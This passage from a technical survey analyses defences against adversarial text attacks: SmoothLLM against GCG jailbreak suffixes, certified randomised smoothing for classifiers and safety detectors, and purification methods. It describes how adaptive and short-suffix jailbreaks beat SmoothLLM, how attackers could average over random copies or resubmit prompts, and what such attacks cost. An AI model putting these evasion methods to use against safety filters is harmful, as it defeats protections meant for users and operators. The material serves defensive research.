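where d_H counts the positions at which the two strings differ. Changing fewer than k characters never stops the attack, and changing k or more always does. Under this assumption, α is simply the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

For the Llama 2 attacks, the average prompt had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. At q = 5%, the defender changes eight characters, on average between four and five of them in the suffix. If k = 5, then α is about 0.51, and a vote over ten copies defeats the attack about 66% of the time. At q = 10%, the defender changes 16 characters, α rises to about 0.99, and the vote practically always defeats the attack. A higher q improves security in this calculation, but it also garbles more of an innocent user's prompt.

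The paper calls this result a certificate, but it covers only k-unstable suffixes, and a defender cannot check whether a suffix nobody has written yet is k-unstable. An attacker who searches for noise-stable suffixes is looking for ones that violate this assumption. Certificates that need no assumption about the attack use a different kind of proof.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real suffixes behave this way. They generated attack prompts with GCG and PAIR for Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how often the prompts still worked as more of their characters changed. Success did not drop to zero at any particular k. It declined exponentially towards a floor above zero, and for GCG suffixes on Llama 2 the fitted curves for the success rate after k changes were

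swaps: 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, and
patches: 0.165 · e^(−0.112k) + 0.043.

| Characters changed | Success after swaps | Success after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |

A floor of 1% or 4% would be harmless if every suffix had the same small chance of success on every copy, because the vote would remove nearly all of it. But the floor is an average, and it may come from a few suffixes that survive almost any change while the rest fail on every copy. Those few would still succeed after the vote however many copies the defender made, as the PAIR prompts on Vicuna seem to have done. Some of the floor may also come from the judge, if it counted confused replies as jailbreaks.

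Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, which they call (k, ε)-unstable. Once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. For swaps, this gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr[at least k changes fall in the suffix].

The worked example in "SmoothLLM" uses a 240-character prompt, including a 100-character suffix, and the defender changes 10% of the characters. The paper takes k = 6 and ε = 0.05 from the curve for swaps, which gives α of at least about 0.93. It reports that ten copies are typically enough to reach a 95% defence success rate. By its formula, two would be enough, since the attack would have to succeed on both.

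The guarantee is therefore very sensitive to ε but not very sensitive to N. If an attacker found suffixes that survived 60% of the time after six changes, the same calculation would guarantee a successful defence only about a third of the time. The estimate of ε comes from attacks that were not designed to survive noise, and the threat model does not let the attacker adapt a suffix to the random copies. Allowing for ε describes old suffixes more accurately than k-instability does, but it does not limit how well a new attack can do.

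### The adaptive test

Robey and colleagues tried to attack their own defence. They argue that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly, because the random copies and the vote make the defended model non-differentiable. They then considered averaging GCG's loss over randomly altered copies, as in expectation over transformation. But changing a character can split one token into several, so the copies have different numbers of tokens, and the attacker cannot average gradients of different sizes.

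They therefore built a surrogate, a differentiable stand-in for the defence that replaces tokens instead of characters. The number of tokens then stays the same in every copy. The attack minimises

(1/N) Σ_j L(request, Z_j),

where each Z_j is a copy of the suffix with q% of its tokens replaced at random, and L is GCG's usual loss on the target opening. They optimised suffixes against the surrogate with GCG and then transferred them to the real SmoothLLM with ten copies. These suffixes were no stronger than the ones optimised against the bare model.

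The test averages over random draws, which many evaluations of randomised defences have not done. Its failure is still weak evidence that SmoothLLM is robust, because the surrogate garbles text differently. If a suffix contains the word "printing", the surrogate might replace it with the unrelated word "harbour", while SmoothLLM might turn it into "pri%ting", which the tokeniser breaks into several fragments. A suffix that still works when whole words are replaced may not work when words are broken into fragments. The surrogate also leaves the request unchanged, whereas SmoothLLM changes characters there too.

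An attacker could keep the surrogate out of the forward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did for images. The attacker would take GCG's shortlist of replacements from the surrogate, or choose candidates at random, and then score every candidate on real character-level copies. Copies with different numbers of tokens are not a problem for scoring, because the loss is a single number whatever the length of the prompt. Non-differentiability therefore makes the attack less convenient but does not rule it out.

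The adaptive attack's failure to improve on the static one is also a warning sign. As with the detector RS&V, it could mean either that the defence is robust or that the search failed, and the experiment does not show which. Knowing how often the suffixes beat the surrogate would help. If they beat it easily, the transfer failed, and a closer surrogate might work. If they did not, GCG may have been too weak to find suffixes that survive noise, as it was too weak to get past the perplexity filter in 2023.

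### I²-GCG against random defences

Chen and colleagues ran I²-GCG, which scores candidates on the complete defended system, against SmoothLLM and two defences that change tokens. One replaces each token with a random token with probability 0.25, and the other masks each token with the same probability. Both then use a diffusion model to restore the text, so their results reflect the restoration as well as the noise. The attacker could append 20 tokens to each of 50 AdvBench requests. The figures are the share of requests the model still refused.

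| Defence | Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | adaptive | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | adaptive | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| Token replacement | adaptive | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Token replacement | static | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Token masking | adaptive | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Token masking | static | 86% | 100% | 100% |

The same attack had made the perplexity filter and several other deterministic defences almost ineffective. Against SmoothLLM, it succeeded on roughly a third of requests, far more than the 2023 adaptive test had suggested. Against the two token defences, it scored 0 to 20 points higher than the static version.

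Chen and colleagues regard all of these figures as loose upper bounds on robustness, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. For example, a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger could turn a harmful request into one that a safety detector classifies as harmless. A detector should therefore have very little true robustness to suffixes of this length, yet in their tests a detector that randomly changed its input had a measured robustness of more than 60%. They conclude that the randomness makes it harder for the search to find adversarial inputs that exist.

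The argument is convincing for a detector, because an attacker can flip its label by changing the meaning of the input. It is weaker for SmoothLLM, because the attacker wants a harmful answer and a suffix that asks for a refusal would only produce a refusal. A 20-token suffix can change the meaning of a request, but this does not prove that any such suffix can make a model comply despite the random perturbations.

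Other results from the same experiments do support the conclusion. The attack that puts examples of a compliant assistant before the request needs no optimisation. Random token replacement cut Vicuna's refusals of these prompts from 66% to 16%, and random masking cut them to 30%. On Llama-3, the refusal rate fell from 86% to 73% with replacement and 69% with masking. Random changes can evidently weaken a model's tendency to refuse. The judge checks only for refusal phrases, so some of these answers may be confused rather than harmful, and the attack uses more text than a 20-token suffix. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the optimised suffixes would have greatly overestimated how often Vicuna refuses with these defences.

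### What a better attack would cost

Standard GCG makes 256,000 checks per suffix. Averaging ten random draws per candidate to get a less noisy score raises this to 2.56 million. Robey and colleagues report that a standard GCG suffix takes about 90 minutes on an A100 graphics card, so the averaged attack would take about 15 hours if time grows in proportion to the number of checks.

Ten draws may not be enough to rank candidates reliably. If one candidate survives 30% of random changes and another survives 40%, counting successes over ten draws each would favour the worse candidate roughly a third of the time. With 100 draws each, that falls to about 7%, but the search now needs 25.6 million runs, which would take about 150 hours on one card or under ten hours on sixteen. The attacker can reduce the noise without further runs by making the same random changes to every candidate in a step,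 since most of the suffix is identical. The loss also gives the attacker more information than a count of successes.

Whether these numbers favour the defence depends on the threat model. The less demanding attack uses about five times the budget that Jain and colleagues proposed as a standard for language models, but even the more demanding one is well within the day of cluster time that Nasr and colleagues would allow.

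Robey and colleagues stress that the defence takes far less computation than the attack, and put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude in the number of queries. With 256,000 queries for the attack and ten copies of the prompt for the defence, the ratio is 25,600, or a little over four orders of magnitude. The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to do the computation. The attacker computes a suffix once and may then reuse it on many requests, while the defender has to run the copies for every prompt from every user. A service with a million prompts a day would have to produce ten million answers.

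Attackers can also resubmit the same prompt, as they could against the diffusion purifiers. If the defender draws new random changes for each submission, a prompt that gets past the vote 10% of the time has the same 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. With ten copies, a prompt needs to work on only about 35% of random copies to reach that 10% rate. Retrying does little for a fragile suffix. One that works on 10% of copies would get past the vote about 0.015% of the time, and 20 submissions would raise that only to 0.3%.

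A defender could derive the random changes from the prompt, so that resubmitting the same text gives the same result, but an attacker could still get a new draw by adding a space or a full stop. Blocking accounts after several refusals would probably be more effective.

### A later attack

Recent attacks have beaten SmoothLLM much more often than GCG did. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, report that their white-box attack succeeded on 99% of requests to Llama-3 with SmoothLLM. Four older attacks, including GCG, succeeded on 1% to 3%, compared with 15% to 42% without a defence. Xiu and colleagues gave every attack 300 iterations, fewer than GCG's usual 500.

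They attribute the result to short, fluent suffixes that keep their meaning when characters change. Their suffixes for Llama-3 averaged about three tokens, and shorter suffixes are much more likely to escape the changes. In a 90-character prompt with a 15-character suffix, changing 5% alters four characters and leaves the suffix untouched in about 48% of copies. For a typical GCG prompt, with 96 of its 168 characters in the suffix, the figure is about 0.1%. Even if any change destroyed the short suffix, it would still get past a vote over ten copies about a third of the time.

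The 99% may somewhat overstate the rate of useful harmful answers. A language model scored the replies for harmfulness, relevance and other qualities, which is a stricter test than looking for refusal phrases. But the attack used scores for the same qualities to choose its targets, so it may have been optimised to score well with the judge as well as to defeat the defence. This is unlikely to account for its 96-point lead over the older attacks, which the same judge scored.

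## What randomised smoothing can prove for text

SmoothLLM withstood its creators' adaptive attack in 2023 but failed against a better attack in 2025. A certificate rules out such failures within a stated set of changes, because it covers every permitted input, including those that no existing attack would find. It holds even if the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited computation. Obfuscated gradients cannot inflate it, because the proof does not involve searching for attacks.

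Proofs of this kind are possible because the defender chooses the noise and knows its distribution. Random changes to two similar texts often produce identical copies, for which the model gives the same output. The more often this happens, the less an attacker can gain by swapping one text for the other.

### The bound for random masking

Suppose the defender masks each token of a text x independently with probability β and gives the masked copy z to a model f. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other. The smoothed score g(x) = E[f(z)] is the average score over the random maskings.

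An attacker replaces d tokens of x to make x′. To compare the two texts, imagine masking the same positions in both.

1. With probability β^d, the mask hides all d changed positions. The two copies are then identical, so f gives them the same score.
2. With probability 1 − β^d, at least one changed token is visible. In the worst case, f gives the copy of x a score of 1 and the copy of x′ a score of 0.

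The averages can therefore differ by at most 1 − β^d, so

g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

If the classifier keeps its label as long as the score is at least τ, the certified radius is the largest whole number d for which

d ≤ log(1 − g(x) + τ) / log β.

If the clean score is 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, the attacker has to reduce the score by more than 0.45. The table shows the lowest score the attacker could reach under the bound.

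| Tokens changed | β = 0.9 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0 |

With a clean score of 0.95, the certificate covers five changes when the defender masks 90% of tokens (β = 0.9) and none when the defender masks half. A perfect clean score would raise the limit at β = 0.9 to six. To cover 20 changes, the length of a standard GCG suffix, the defender would have to mask just over 97% of tokens and still get a clean score of 0.95.

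Such heavy masking makes a high clean score hard to reach. At β = 0.9, about 35% of the copies of a ten-word film review have every word masked, and the classifier must give all these blank copies the same label. If that label is "positive", a ten-word negative review cannot score above 0.65, and its certificate covers at most one change.

Longer texts lose less accuracy under masking, but the loss also depends on the task. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with RanMASK set to hide 90% of the words. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.7% on spam emails, from 93.5% to 86.9% on IMDB reviews, and from 69.3% to 57.2% on Yelp reviews, which have five possible ratings. A few words are probably enough to recognise spam, but not to tell a three-star review from a four-star one.

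### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues extend this argument to other kinds of noise by treating it as a knapsack problem. The items are the noisy texts z that the defender might draw. Each item's weight is p(z | x), its probability given the original text x, and its value is p(z | x′), its probability given the altered text x′.

The defender knows only the model's average score on noisy versions of the original text x, so the proof must hold for any model with that average. The worst such model scores well on noisy texts that are likely under x and unlikely under the attacked text x′. Its score after the attack can be found by sorting the noisy texts z by the ratio p(z | x′) / p(z | x) and adding up p(z | x), starting from the lowest ratio, until the sum equals g(x). The sum of p(z | x′) over the same texts is the lowest score the attacker can reach.

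With masking, the ratio is either 0 or 1. A copy that shows at least one changed token cannot come from x′, so its ratio is 0, and these copies weigh 1 − β^d in total. The remaining copies are equally likely under both texts, so their ratio is 1. In the example with β = 0.9 and five changes, the copies with ratio 0 fill 0.41 of the knapsack and add no value. Copies with ratio 1 must fill the other 0.54, so the total value is 0.54, as before.

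A model that behaves exactly like this is possible in theory, so no proof that uses only the clean score can give a better bound. Chen and colleagues suggest also using the model's scores on several other reference texts, but this would make the problem much harder to solve. With Gaussian noise, their method gives the standard certificate for image classifiers, Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the amount of noise and d is the distance between the images.

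The defender can replace tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them. For the same β and the same clean score, replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking. A copy made by replacement has exactly the same distribution as a masked copy with every mask filled by a random token and a small, suitably chosen share of the visible tokens replaced too. Running any model on replaced text is therefore equivalent to running some other model on masked text. The masking bound covers every such model, so it also holds for replacement.

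The advantage of random words over masks shrinks as the vocabulary grows and is small for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. It also disappears if random words lower the model's clean score more than masks do.

### Radii for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues turned language models into detectors by changing the system prompt so that the models label prompts as harmful or harmless, then certified these detectors. They tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench with β = 0.1. The table shows the average certified radius, measured in tokens for masking and replacement and in characters for SmoothLLM's noise.

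| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Replacement | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| SmoothLLM (characters) | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The character certificate requires no assumption about how fragile a suffix is, unlike the guarantee in the original SmoothLLM paper. But it covers about four characters, and the GCG suffixes in that paper averaged 96 characters.

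The last column comes from a rough estimate of how many tokens an attacker must change to make a request harmless. Chen and colleagues counted by hand how many tokens carry the harmful meaning of each request, and subtracted one. For example, one swap turns "How do I make a bomb?" into the harmless "How do I make a cake?", and a certificate that covered this swap would guarantee that the detector flags both questions. By this measure, the GPT-4o detector is already close to the limit, and a much larger radius would mostly guarantee false alarms. The same problem affects every certificate that allows arbitrary swaps. If it covers one changed word in "The film was funny", the classifier must also label "The film was dull" positive.

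These radii also depend on an unusually low threshold. The detector flags a prompt if its smoothed score is at least 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one harmful-looking noisy copy in 22,000. With β = 0.1, a single change can reduce the score by up to 0.9, so masking cannot certify anything at a threshold of 0.1 unless the clean score is 1. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six configurations with a threshold of 0.1, the average radius fell to zero. They had chosen the low threshold using harmless prompts from MT-Bench, and they note that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

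A second experiment left the first ten tokens of each request untouched, added padding at the end, and applied noise to the rest, including the padding. This models an attacker who can change only the later part of the prompt. With Llama-3-8B and β = 0.25, the average radius was 6.41 tokens for replacement and 6.57 for masking. With β = 0.5, it rose to 11.47 and 12.35. At β = 1 it is infinite, because the detector then ignores everything after the tenth token. The radius counts replaced tokens in the padded region, so a radius of six doesn't prove that appending any six-token suffix would have no effect.

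Kumar and colleagues proposed a related method in 2023. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender runs a detector on versions of the prompt with fewer than k tokens deleted and treats the prompt as harmful if the detector flags any of them. If the attacker has added a suffix shorter than k tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so the defence is guaranteed to catch the attack at least as often as the detector catches plain harmful requests. But checking many versions also gives the detector more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

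These proofs all concern a detector's verdict. To certify a chat model's answers directly, f could be the probability that the model does not begin its reply with "Sure", the opening that many suffix attacks aim for. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the masking bound would require masking more than 99.99% of tokens to certify against one change. Even then, an attacker could aim for a different opening. Chen and colleagues also consider letting a judge decide whether each answer is safe, but they expect a useful certificate to be difficult to obtain, and they tested only detectors.

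### Synonyms, reordering, insertions and deletions

Smoothing by masking or replacing words certifies only against substitutions. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) also certifies against reordering, insertion and deletion. *CERT-ED* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) randomly deletes words and certifies against any mixture of edits. *AdaptDel* extends it by deleting a larger share of the words from longer texts.

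| Method | Random changes | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | synonyms from fixed lists | swaps within those lists |
| RanMASK | hiding a fixed share of words | any word substitutions |
| Text-CRS | different noise for each kind of change | synonym swaps, reordering, insertions, deletions |
| CERT-ED | deleting a fixed share of words | any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions |
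| AdaptDel | deleting more words from longer texts | the same as CERT-ED |

SAFER's guarantee is more meaningful because it covers only synonym swaps, which usually preserve the label. Its proof has the same structure as the masking bound. Suppose "funny" and "laughable" each have a list of ten synonyms, and the lists share eight words. A random draw from either list then picks a shared word four fifths of the time, so swapping one word for the other can reduce the smoothed score by at most 0.2. If the lists were identical, the swap would have no effect. The proof does not cover attacks that use words outside the lists.

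Text-CRS works with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a model. It uses a different kind of noise for each of the four operations:

- For synonym swaps, it adds noise from a staircase-shaped distribution, which makes closer synonyms more likely.
- For reordering, it shuffles word positions uniformly.
- For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings.
- For deletions, it sets randomly chosen embeddings to zero.

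Zhang and colleagues tested it on three datasets with BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks, 64% higher than the best earlier methods. That average does not show how many words an attacker could change.

Zhang and colleagues consider Text-CRS's radii practical because they correspond to changed words. But Huang and colleagues argue that certificates of this type apply to distances between embeddings and typically do not cover even one arbitrary edit to the text.

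### Deleting words to certify any edit

The proof for random deletion again relies on identical copies. If an attacker inserts a word into a review, every word after it moves one place, so masking the same positions in both texts no longer produces identical copies. Random deletion can remove the inserted word without leaving a gap, so copies of the two texts can still match.

Let n be the length of the original text, n′ the length of the edited one, and m the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. If the defender deletes each word with probability p, then, apart from a negligible correction,

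g(x′) ≥ p^(n′−n) · (g(x) − 1 + p^(n−m)).

For d substitutions, the lengths are equal and n − m = d, so the bound is the same as the masking bound. For d insertions, nothing from the original is lost and the bound is p^d · g(x). With p = 0.9, a clean score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the certificate covers 5 substitutions, 6 insertions or 21 deletions. Since the attacker may choose any mixture, the certified radius is 5. The defender gains protection against insertions and deletions without losing any against substitutions.

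AdaptDel raises the deletion rate for longer texts, because they remain readable with a larger share of their words missing. For a text of n words, the rate is max(p_min, 1 − k/n), so the defender keeps about k words of any long text. In the IMDB experiment, p_min was 0.9 and k was 23, so a 231-word review lost about 90% of its words and a 460-word review lost 95%.

This makes the proof harder, because an edit that changes the length of the text also changes its deletion rate. Huang and colleagues bound the effect with another knapsack problem and check every combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts within the radius. A second version, AdaptDel+, uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

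The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the average certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. The minimum deletion rate for AdaptDel and the fixed rates for RanMASK and CERT-ED were all 90%.

| Dataset | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 69.3% | 57.2%, 0.61 | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
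| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2.33 | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin, emails | 98.0% | 97.7%, 5.09 | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9%, 4.83 | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The original table labels the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows wrongly, but a second table in the paper shows which is which.)

CERT-ED's radii are about the same as RanMASK's but cover more kinds of edit, so CERT-ED is the better certificate. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on spam and unreliable news, but barely increases it on Yelp. Huang and colleagues also emphasise that the certified set contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. This amounts to only about five to seven more words, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly a million or more.

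They also varied the minimum deletion rate for AdaptDel, which shows how accuracy falls as the radius grows:

| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9%, 0.16 | 94.6%, 0.34 | 98.2%, 0.53 |
| 70% | 65.3%, 0.41 | 91.3%, 1.01 | 98.0%, 1.61 |
| 90% | 57.0%, 0.99 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 97.7%, 6.25 |
| 95% | 48.4%, 1.41 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 97.7%, 11.58 |

Certification barely reduces accuracy on spam, but on Yelp it reduces accuracy by about 20 points, and the certified radius is still below two words.

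### How many copies the proof needs

A defender estimates the smoothed score from randomly masked copies of the text and uses a lower confidence bound on that score in the certificate. Computing the score exactly is infeasible, since even a 44-word text has about 18 trillion possible maskings.

Chen and colleagues used a million copies of each prompt and a 99% confidence bound. With 100 copies, the bound is 0.955 even if every copy looks harmful, and masking at β = 0.1 then certifies a single change. With 10,000 copies, masking can certify up to three changes, and with a million, up to four. In their experiments, cutting the number of copies from a million to 10,000 reduced the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text, which took AdaptDel two to four seconds on one graphics card and RanMASK 9 to 15 seconds.

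The confidence level applies to each text separately. At 99% confidence, each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 certificates is wrong could be as high as 40%.

The certificate also applies to the exact smoothed score, while a deployed classifier estimates that score from a limited number of copies. In the masking example with five changes, the guaranteed score is 0.54. At that score, a vote over 100 copies would give the wrong label nearly one time in five, and an attacker who can resubmit the text needs only one error. With 1,000 copies, the error rate falls to about one in 200. The detector with the very low threshold is much less practical, because if a prompt's score is exactly at that threshold, the defender needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one that looks harmful.

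### Attacks on classifiers with certificates

Huang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifiers with five published methods, using 200 texts from each of three datasets and allowing 3,000 queries or two hours per text. CLARE and BAE-I can insert words as well as replace them, and DeepWordBug introduces misspellings. The table compares the smoothed classifiers' accuracy under attack on IMDB with that of FreeLB, an adversarial training method with no certificate.

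| Attack | AdaptDel | CERT-ED | RanMASK | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE-I | 66.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| CLARE | 66.5% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 54.0% | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 57.5% | 58.0% | 53.5% | 6.0% |
| TextFooler | 48.5% | 53.0% | 43.0% | 10.0% |

AdaptDel's larger certified radius did not make it more robust to these attacks than CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues point out that they designed AdaptDel to improve the provable worst case, which does not necessarily help against particular search methods. All three smoothed classifiers did far better than FreeLB against BERT-Attack and TextFooler. On spam and unreliable news, the smoothed classifiers kept at least 90% accuracy under every attack.

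These figures are upper bounds on robustness and are probably loose. Huang and colleagues counted an attack that ran out of time or queries as a failure, and each query returned a noisy result from 100 copies. They don't describe an attack that averages over repeated queries, so some of the apparent robustness may again come from the attack's search stalling.

The certified radii are also too small to give much assurance against these attacks. AdaptDel certified 2.86 edits on an average IMDB review, while TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or roughly 14 in a review of average length, when it attacked an undefended BERT classifier. For reviews with 3 to 14 changed words, there is usually neither a proof that the classifier is safe nor a thorough attempt to break it.

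## Purification: restoring or rewriting the input

Certifying robustness to more than a few changed words requires masking so much of the text that little remains for the classifier to use. A purifier fills in the masked words or rewrites the whole text, so the classifier receives complete sentences.

### Masking words and filling the gaps

Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, use BERT to repair the text:

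1. Make several copies of the text. In each one, hide random words or insert extra gaps between words.
2. Have BERT fill every gap with the word it predicts.
3. Classify the refilled copies and average the class probabilities.

The same BERT model fills the gaps and classifies the text. It is trained on both tasks, with small adversarial changes to the word vectors. Li and colleagues ran the attacks on the defended classifier, which made the attacks so slow that later experiments used only 100 texts. The table gives accuracy for a BERT classifier. The number of synonyms is how many replacements the attack may try for each word.

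| Dataset | Defence | No attack | TextFooler, 12 synonyms | TextFooler, 50 synonyms | BERT-Attack, 48 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | none | 94.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| IMDB | purification | 93.0% | 81.5% | 51.0% | 44.5% |
| AG's News | none | 92.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 14.1% |
| AG's News | purification | 90.6% | 61.5% | 34.9% | 22.5% |

The defence weakens considerably when the attacker has more synonyms. On AG's News, it adds only 8 points against BERT-Attack. Part of the gain may come from the adversarial training. FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB that does not change the input, kept 45.3% accuracy on IMDB against TextFooler with 50 synonyms, only 6 points less than purification.

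*MaskPure* drops the adversarial training. It makes 11 copies of the input, hides 30% of the words in each, and fills them in with a separate language model fine-tuned on the same dataset. The paper compares three ways of reporting the result, which determine what a score-based attacker sees. The figures are accuracy under attack on AG's News.

| What the attacker sees | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 synonyms | TextFooler, 50 synonyms |
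|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, classifier's scores | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average scores over the copies | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Share of votes for each label | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winning label only, with a score of 1 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

The last two rows are the same classifier, because both take a majority vote and so return the same label for the same copies. The 14.7-point difference in the last column therefore can't reflect a difference in robustness. It arises because TextFooler gets no useful feedback when every score is 0 or 1. *MaskPure* acknowledges that such defences trick greedy searches and calls for attacks that can handle votes, but it still compares its best row with other defences.

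The 53.5% with averaged scores is more credible, though a rough calculation suggests that a better search could lower it a good deal. With 30% of the words hidden, each planted word survives in about 70% of copies. If the attack needs three planted words together, all three survive in only 34% of copies, and the vote usually restores the correct label. If the attacker instead plants five words, any three of which are enough, at least three survive in 84% of copies, and the vote returns the wrong label. TextFooler stops at the first wrong label, so it rarely plants spare words.

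The paper also reports a certificate, based on the same bound as for random masking. It gives a median radius of one word when the defender hides 10% to 50% of the words, and two words at 60% or 70%. These figures appear too high. When 30% of the words are hidden, a single changed word stays visible in 70% of copies. The bound therefore guarantees the correct label in at most 30% of copies, but the proof requires more than half. Every radius in the table would fit the bound if it were one word lower.

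### Corrupting, correcting and filtering

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RMLM*, combine random synonyms, a BERT model that corrects the text, and a filter. One of their stated aims is to confuse the attacker. When a text arrives, the defence does the following:

1. It selects about 25% of the tokens. Half of these become random synonyms, and the rest become a blank marker, an "unknown word" marker or a random token, or stay unchanged.
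2. The corrector, which has learned to undo this kind of damage, reads the corrupted text. The defence samples two restored versions from its predictions.
3. The classifier labels both versions. If the labels differ, the filter treats the text as adversarial. It skips this check when the classifier is unsure about either version, because short genuine texts often fail it.
4. The defence returns the classifier's scores for the version it is surer about.

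The corrector and the classifier also train together, so the classifier learns from many restored texts. On AG's News, a BERT classifier's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 39.0% to 81.0%, while its accuracy without an attack fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the jointly trained classifier alone, without changing the input at all. The results on IMDB show how much of the robustness comes from training:

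| Version | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Jointly trained classifier alone | 38.3% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Complete defence | 47.6% | 54.7% | 32.5% |

Corrupting and correcting the text adds 21 points against TextFooler and 9 against PWWS, but nothing against BERT-Attack. Training on damaged inputs similarly accounted for most of ME-Net's robustness on images. BERT is probably bad at correcting BERT-Attack's swaps because the attack chooses words to which BERT assigns high probability.

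Wang and colleagues, unlike those who built the other purifiers for classifiers, designed an attack on their own defence. It extends PWWS, a search that uses the classifier's scores rather than gradients, by inserting special markers such as BERT's symbol for a hidden word. The corrector tends to turn these markers into ordinary words, which may change the context enough to mislead the classifier. Wang and colleagues also switched off the exemption for uncertain texts, which makes the filter stricter. The table shows accuracy for a BERT classifier, with the share of words changed in brackets.

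| Dataset | No defence, PWWS | Defence, PWWS | Defence, adapted PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 45.1% (27%) | 76.3% (43%) | 46.4% (63%) |
| IMDB | 6.7% (18%) | 50.4% (45%) | 33.4% (84%) |
| SST-2 | 23.0% (17%) | 44.1% (28%) | 18.7% (52%) |

The adapted attack removed the whole gain on AG's News and SST-2, but only about 40% of it on IMDB. It needed just 41% to 48% more queries than ordinary PWWS. Wang and colleagues say it was not a complete success because it changed so many words. This objection is fair, since a review with 84% of its words changed may no longer express the same opinion. A defender could also block this version of the attack by stripping the markers from incoming text. But the search apparently relied on one random run per query, and a search that averaged over runs might need fewer changes.

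### Denoising the classifier's hidden states

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, leave the words alone and clean up the classifier's internal representation. They first train the classifier adversarially, then freeze it and train a small diffusion layer to recognise random noise in the hidden state h, the vectors that BERT computes just before the final classification. At inference, the defence makes ten noisy copies,

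h_noisy = √ᾱ · h + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ is close to 1, so the noise is light. The diffusion layer removes noise from each copy in five steps, and the classifier labels the average of the ten results. The noise enters after BERT has read the text, so BERT has to run only once.

Adding purification to FreeLB++ adversarial training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG's News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB, with practically no loss on unaltered texts. The attacks queried the defended classifier directly. Li and colleagues also report gains against two white-box attacks.

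They give two reasons for the improvement. First, the denoised representation of an altered text is closer to that of the original, which would be real robustness. Second, the vulnerable words are harder for an attacker to find, which might only hinder the search. TextFooler used 877 queries per text on AG's News, compared with 426 against FreeLB++ alone. The diffusion layer learned to remove random noise from the representations of genuine texts, but an attacker's word swaps shift the representation in a chosen direction, and the layer is not guaranteed to remove that shift.

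Li and colleagues also reran other defences under their own attack settings. The RMLM defence kept 45.6% accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler, compared with 81.0% in its own paper. The undefended classifier scored 10.2% in Li and colleagues' tests and 39.0% in the RMLM paper. Two papers that use the same attack on the same dataset can test against very different attackers because their rules for permitted synonyms and changes differ.

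### Rewriting with a language model

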